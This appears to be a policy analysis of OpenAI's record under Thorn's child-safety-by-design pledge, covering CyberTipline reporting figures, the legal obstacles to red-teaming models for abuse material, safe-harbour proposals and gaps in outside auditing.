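Separately from Thorn's process, OpenAI publishes how many reports it makes to the CyberTipline, NCMEC's system for reporting suspected child exploitation. NCMEC reviews the reports and passes them to law enforcement. The 2025 figures below come from OpenAI's report for the half-year they cover, and the 2026 figures come from its *Trust & transparency* page.

| Period | CyberTipline reports | Pieces of content | Content per report |
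|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.43 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 0.99 |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.00 |

The number of reports grew about 79-fold from the first half of 2024 to the first half of 2025, and by 69% over the following year. Without figures for July to December of 2024 and 2025, it is impossible to tell whether reporting rose steadily or jumped after a particular change.

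Part of the 79-fold increase comes from a drop in the amount of content per report. Content grew about 23-fold over the same year, while the average per report fell from 3.4 pieces to about one. At the 2024 average, the content from early 2025 would have filled about 21,700 reports instead of 75,027. OpenAI may have started filing a separate report for each image, or the typical case may have changed. The average stayed almost the same the following year, so the 69% rise has another cause.

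A 23-fold increase in content is still very large. OpenAI's 2025 report defines the two counts but doesn't explain the growth. More people using ChatGPT would raise the counts even if the share of abusive users stayed the same. New features probably contributed too, since OpenAI launched Sora and GPT-4o's image generation after June 2024. Greater review capacity is another possible cause. If a person has to check every flagged image, hiring more reviewers lets the company confirm and report more of them.

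Invoke's much smaller numbers show how abruptly such counts can change. In October 2024, Thorn recorded 73 prompts that Invoke had detected and reported to NCMEC. By January 2025, the running total was 2,822. Between those dates, Invoke had replaced an outside monitoring tool with its own system. More abuse may account for some of the 39-fold increase, but the sudden rise alongside a change of detector is good reason to suspect that the new system accounts for much of it.

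The law also changed when the REPORT Act of 2024 required companies to report the online enticement of children and child sex trafficking as well as CSAM. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* attributes a sharp rise in reports during the first half of 2025 to the act. The act probably explains little of OpenAI's increase, though. Enticement often consists of written messages, while OpenAI's reports still contain about one piece of content each, and the company gives images and videos as examples of content.

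Abuse may also have grown. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 400,000 reports that year with some connection to generative AI. Over 182,000 of them involved offenders who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated CSAM. OpenAI does not publish the breakdown needed to tell how much of the growth in its own reports reflects such offences.

The counts also cannot measure how often OpenAI's safeguards fail. OpenAI files a report when its system blocks an upload of a known abuse image, even though the safeguard worked, but files nothing when ChatGPT produces an abusive story that no classifier flags. The published totals do not separate uploads, requests and material generated by OpenAI's models, and only the generated material would indicate that a model had produced something it should not have. Better detection also raises the count. If a company finds 500 of 1,000 abusive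 uploads one year and 900 of 1,000 the next, its reports rise by 80% with no change in abuse.

The totals also include repeats. OpenAI counts the same image again when it appears in another account, and it counts each supplementary report about a serious case. The number of reports therefore does not equal the number of offenders, children or distinct images. NCMEC cautions that its figures represent "only a level of reporting" and do not measure how common abuse is.

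For the same reason, ranking companies by these numbers would be a mistake. Google told Thorn that it had reported more than 600 instances of CSAM uploaded in prompts to its generative AI products in 2024, far fewer than OpenAI reported in half of 2025. But Google's figure covers only images found through hash matching, while OpenAI also reports new images and requests. Mistral AI reported no instances of CSAM in uploads to its models, but it had stopped using Thorn's hash-matching service and was relying on its own classifiers, whose accuracy it declined to disclose.

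NCMEC provides a little outside evidence about the quality of OpenAI's reports. In its 2025 report, NCMEC named twelve companies whose reports mostly lacked the information needed to locate the offence. Without a location, NCMEC can't refer a case to the right police force. The list includes Amazon AI Services and Invoke, both connected to the pledge, as well as the AI companies Character Technologies and X.AI. OpenAI is not on the list. NCMEC considered every company that had made at least 100 reports, so no more than half of OpenAI's reports can have had this problem. A high number of reports is also weak evidence of progress. Invoke, for example, had told Thorn about 3,302 reports to NCMEC, but most of those it made in 2025 left out information police need.

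### The second year

No second annual report, covering April 2025 to April 2026, appears to exist. Thorn's list of progress reports did not include one in late May 2026, but that was still early, since a six-month delay like the first one would have put publication in October. Thorn now says annual reporting is for companies "who choose to participate", which is looser than what the companies accepted in 2024. OpenAI's own promise to publish annual updates didn't depend on Thorn, so the company could have published its answers itself.

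OpenAI published its Child Safety Blueprint in April 2026. *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint* sets out three priorities for the United States: updating laws to cover AI-generated and altered CSAM, improving how companies report abuse and coordinate with investigators, and building safety-by-design measures into AI systems. OpenAI consulted NCMEC, Thorn, and attorneys general Jeff Jackson of North Carolina and Derek Brown of Utah, who lead an AI task force for the Attorney General Alliance.

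The third priority comes close to the pledge and uses its central phrase. But OpenAI never mentions the 2024 commitments in the announcement or goes through the sub-principles. It refers briefly to its existing safeguards and otherwise discusses what lawmakers and the industry should do next. Better laws could help with some of the problems the signatories described to Thorn, such as the legal limits on testing. As an account of what OpenAI did in the pledge's second year, though, the announcement contains less than the survey answers did.

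The material OpenAI released on 16 November 2026 is more useful for judging its work. OpenAI presented the new classifier, the ChatGPT warnings and the advice to developers as building on the Blueprint and its existing efforts against abuse. The advice provides some of the developer support missing from its 2025 answer. The classifier's model card includes the kind of test results and known limitations that OpenAI had left out of its answers to Thorn. But the card covers only one detection tool, and OpenAI has published no comparable account of how it cleans its training data or how often its models produce abusive material.

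## What outsiders have been able to check

Nobody audits OpenAI as part of the pledge. Thorn published the company's answers without checking them. The outside judgements relevant to OpenAI's record each cover a small part of the company's work.

The most useful outside checks concern detection. Two companies, fal and SafetyKit, tried OpenAI's new classifier and reported figures. Rodriguez and colleagues drew attention to its poor results for Black children, and NCMEC left OpenAI off its list of companies whose reports mostly lacked a location. These judgements are somewhat credible because each could have been unfavourable to OpenAI, and one was. But none of them covers training data or what the models produce.

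Praise for OpenAI is weaker evidence. The NCMEC testimony that OpenAI cited to two senators dates from March 2024, a month before the pledge, so it can't show whether the company kept its promises. After OpenAI published its Blueprint in April 2026, NCMEC's chief executive, Michelle DeLaune, said she was "encouraged to see companies like OpenAI reflect" on building in safeguards from the start, according to CoinGeek's *OpenAI blueprint targets AI-enabled child exploitation*. NCMEC had advised OpenAI on the Blueprint, and DeLaune was welcoming a plan rather than assessing how well OpenAI's existing safeguards work.

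Some outside testing addresses a related problem. KORA's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety and the Results are Concerning* asks AI companies to share anonymised usage data, because only the companies can see what children ask chatbots and when a child shows distress. Anyone trying to check the pledge faces a similar obstacle, since OpenAI holds the records of what people asked for and what its models produced.

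### Why testing is hard

Nobody in the United States can safely test whether an image model produces AIG-CSAM by attacking it, the way security researchers test software, because a successful attack would create illegal material. *Position* (2026), by researchers at Thorn and Carnegie Mellon University, points out that CSAM is the only kind of media that is illegal to create, possess or distribute under US law.

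OpenAI writes that it is illegal to red-team AI models with CSAM, "even simulated". In conference slides from September 2025, Thorn instead refers to "legal ambiguity" over red-teaming for images and videos. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, reports that such material is generally illegal, with some nuances, and that federal law does not protect companies or researchers who test for it.

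The legal uncertainty probably prevents some lawful tests too. David Rust-Smith, a machine-learning engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that Thorn would do more red-teaming if it could, but holds back because it can't tell which parts are legally risky. According to Mithani, NCMEC is the only group the federal government authorises to handle CSAM. When one of Thorn's detection models performs badly, its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who may lawfully store and review the material. If Thorn has to work this way, a university researcher without such partners has little chance of testing OpenAI's image generator directly.

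Mithani found that few companies publicly discuss red-teaming for AIG-CSAM, possibly because they fear the legal consequences. That fear may partly explain why OpenAI told Thorn that it red-teams its models but gave no results. It is a less convincing explanation for the lack of results for ChatGPT's written answers, because Thorn's slides mention legal ambiguity only for images and videos. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mithani that the company's in-house experts red-team for child sexual exploitation material.

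Testers can avoid creating illegal material by using indirect methods, such as scoring a model separately for children and for adult sexual content, as Thorn suggests. Such a test examines the model without the filters around it, so a high score on both doesn't establish that an abusive request would get through ChatGPT's other defences.

Researchers can also study harmless combinations of concepts. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, described preliminary results from one such study to Mithani. Her team filtered out about 94% of a model's training data for a particular concept, such as images of children, and found that the model could still draw a child wearing glasses. The result may not carry over to sexual content, which is very different from glasses. If it does, an auditor could confirm that OpenAI had removed most of the risky images from its training data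 and still not know whether the model could combine children with sexual content.

### Legal protection for testers

OpenAI argues that the ban on creating CSAM protects children but also makes safeguards against this material harder to test. It wants governments to support closer cooperation between technology companies, police and advocacy groups. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, similarly argues for a safe harbour law, which would protect people from prosecution for specified kinds of testing. She told Mithani that testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while offenders face no such limit.

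One objection is that offenders could pose as safety workers to get the same immunity. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting it to a company's employees and contractors. This would make the immunity harder to abuse but do little to help independent checking. OpenAI could test its own models and choose its outside testers, while a researcher it had not hired would still risk prosecution.

The New York bill that OpenAI supports is much narrower than a safe harbour. The Child Sexual Abuse Material Prevention Act (New York State Senate, *Assembly Bill A3997*, 2025), which Assemblymember Bores introduced on 30 January 2025, would amend the state offence of unlawfully disseminating or publishing an intimate image. It would exempt work to prevent, identify or report such images in collaboration with law enforcement or NCMEC. The federal ban on creating or possessing CSAM would still apply, so the bill would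 not permit the red-teaming that OpenAI says is illegal.

OpenAI's September 2025 post mentions the bill straight after complaining about red-teaming, which makes the two look more closely connected than they are. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Support* is more accurate. It argues for clear protection for reporting, cooperation and detection, and never mentions red-teaming. It also lists OpenAI's "Safety by Design commitments" in seven points, including stress-testing and research. Like the April 2024 list, this one omits provenance, but it adds age restrictions, which aren't among Thorn's nine sub-principles.

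The Assembly version of the bill was in committee in November 2025, and Smith & Moses still listed the Senate version as in committee in May 2026. In its *Child Protection Blueprint*, OpenAI also asks states to enable a "good-faith CSAM prevention safe harbor". Arkansas already exempts adversarial testing from its law on possessing CSAM, but Mithani notes that this does not protect testers from stricter federal law.

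The Justice Department could publish a letter promising not to prosecute good-faith testers, much as it did for security researchers in 2022, or the president could issue an executive order. Pfefferkorn prefers a narrow statute because a later administration could withdraw either of those. She also said some people in Congress oppose protecting testers because they see it as a favour to large technology companies that they think deserve punishment.

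Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim have proposed a different kind of protection. Their bill on CSAM in training data would shield companies that follow its guidelines in good faith, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training data*. Cornyn's office says many companies don't screen their datasets for harmful material because of the size of the data and the computing power required. The bill might encourage more companies to screen their data, but that is different from testing what a finished model can produce.

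In November 2025, British peers heard that testers could face prosecution if they created illegal images during a test, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The government argued in a memorandum published by the UK Parliament that developers cannot tell when their safeguards fail or verify that a fix works.

Section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows the Secretary of State to make regulations creating a defence for authorised people who test whether a technology can produce prohibited material. The defence covers offences including making and possessing indecent photographs of children. The minister can attach conditions to an authorisation, withdraw it and charge fees. The section came into force on 29 June 2026, but a tester has no protection until the minister has made the regulations and authorised that tester.

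The same Act makes it an offence to make or possess AI models adapted to produce CSAM, though this offence did not take effect when the Act passed. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet says the offence is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers. The testing defence could also allow approved organisations to possess such models to study them.

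The British approach is better suited to independent checks than Pfefferkorn's proposal because the government chooses the testers. But a government-approved tester would still need OpenAI's cooperation to examine ChatGPT, since OpenAI's policy is to ban and report anyone who tries to generate CSAM. British approval would also be no defence under the US law that applies to OpenAI.

### Thorn's plan and the first year's lessons

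Because direct testing is so restricted, outsiders rely heavily on Thorn's slower plan of published reports, technical standards and advice to lawmakers. So far, only the reports have provided specific information about OpenAI.

Portnoff and Simpson report that in the first year the signatories together blocked hundreds of thousands of attempts to generate harmful content and removed hundreds of models built to create abuse imagery. Portnoff and Simpson conclude that safety by design is effective "when implemented with intention and rigor". The totals can't support that conclusion, because they come from the companies, nobody verified them, and they don't include the attempts that succeeded. They also don't show OpenAI's share of the work.

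The lessons about what is still missing are more informative. They also describe the signatories as a group, not OpenAI specifically, but several concern subjects on which OpenAI has disclosed little.

General filters for adult content can miss CSAM and CSEM when companies use them to clean training data. Some abuse material, for example, is crudely made to hide where it came from and may lack the features these filters look for. Portnoff and Simpson therefore call for specialised tools and expert review. OpenAI did not tell Thorn how it cleans its training data, so outsiders can't judge whether this problem affects OpenAI. Portnoff and Simpson also warn that removing CSAM is not enough, because models can combine concepts they learned separately (compositional generalisation). Outsiders can't tell what OpenAI does about that either.

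The lesson that provenance metadata is too easy to strip applies directly to OpenAI's use of C2PA. Hidden watermarks are harder to remove, but Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) report in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* that the watermarks that best survive removal attempts tend to be easier to steal and forge. A forged watermark on a real photograph could lead investigators to believe that the image was AI-generated and that there was no child to find.

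The newest gap is in safeguards for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and models that write software. Portnoff and Simpson saw no meaningful safeguards against using these tools to build "nudifying" services or automate sexual extortion. OpenAI sells both kinds of product. Keeping nudifying sites out of ChatGPT's search results doesn't stop someone from asking a model to write the code for a new one. The threat from agents may still be mostly in the future. Kale and colleagues write that criminals already used agents in other crimes but had not yet adopted them for child sexual exploitation.

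Portnoff and Simpson also found that third-party assessments widen the range of what companies test and can expose internal teams' blind spots. This is consistent with OpenAI's experience with Sora, where outside testers found weak spots in the safeguards.

### Thorn's several roles

Thorn led the drafting of the principles, compiles the progress reports and supplies OpenAI with detection tools. It also sells advice to AI companies. Thorn's chief executive, Julie Cordua, has discussed online harm to children with OpenAI's Chelsea Carlson at an event on the OpenAI Forum.

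This creates a conflict of interest. Thorn could lose a customer if it published a harsh report on OpenAI, and some of its findings support its own sales. For example, its conclusion that companies need specialised CSAM detection is also a reason to buy Safer. That conclusion may well be right, but it would be more persuasive from an organisation that didn't sell detection tools.

There are good reasons for Thorn to be involved anyway. Few organisations know as much about how offenders work, and Thorn already has relationships with partners who can lawfully review abuse material. It discloses that it did not verify the companies' answers, and it published long lists of gaps for the companies that agreed to an analysis. Thorn (2026) also recommends in a product sheet that AI developers "enable independent safety audits".

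Thorn does not claim to certify that OpenAI kept the pledge. If it did, its commercial ties would be a serious problem. The voluntary reporting rules limited what outsiders learned more than those ties did, since a compiler with no commercial interests would have had the same sparse answers to publish.

### What could make outside checks routine

An auditor needs an agreed list of things to check, and the principles are too general to serve as one. In 2024, Thorn led the creation of a working group at the IEEE, the engineering organisation whose standards include Wi-Fi, to turn safety by design into an international "recommended practice". The group voted in September 2025 to send its draft to ballot. A recommended practice is advice, so approval would not bind OpenAI, but it would give customers, regulators and auditors a common measure they could apply.

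In December 2025, Thorn and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, released a safety protocol on AI-generated child sexual exploitation and abuse. It covers training, deployment, hosting and moderation, and is meant for developers and companies that host models. Thorn says it extends the 2024 principles and adds new practices. The institute's involvement gives the protocol government backing, but Thorn describes it as a roadmap and mentions no signatories or inspections in the announcement.

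The European Union's code of practice for AI, to which Thorn contributed, may have more force because it is tied to a law, the EU AI Act. According to Portnoff and Simpson, the code requires companies to document how they remove CSAM from training data and to treat CSAM as a systemic risk. For a regulator, at least, such documentation would be a clear improvement on the single sentence about training data that OpenAI gave Thorn, though the public might never see it.

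Even with a standard and legal permission, auditors would lack some of the methods they need. Kale and colleagues describe 15 open problems, several of which concern checking. There is no public benchmark for tools that detect abusive prompts and outputs, and no standard datasets for testing whether a model can produce AIG-CSAM. A fixed benchmark would also go out of date quickly as offenders changed their methods. Current techniques for finding out whether a model was trained on CSAM involve prompting it for abusive images, which is illegal in the United States. Kale and colleagues suggest developing audits that need no images, perhaps by examining the model's internal workings, but nobody has explored that approach for CSAM.

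Testing the model alone would also leave out much of what OpenAI relies on, including its upload scanning, human reviewers and account bans. Kale and colleagues note that most safety assessments look at individual models, and that methods for assessing whole systems are lacking. An auditor of ChatGPT would need to know what each safeguard caught and what got past all of them, and only OpenAI's internal records could show this.

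Detailed model cards help outsiders judge a company's safeguards, but Kale and colleagues warn that they can also help offenders find the most vulnerable models. OpenAI therefore has a legitimate reason to withhold some details from the public. It has much less reason to withhold them from a trusted auditor working in confidence, but Kale and colleagues doubt that companies have enough incentive to give auditors the access they would need.
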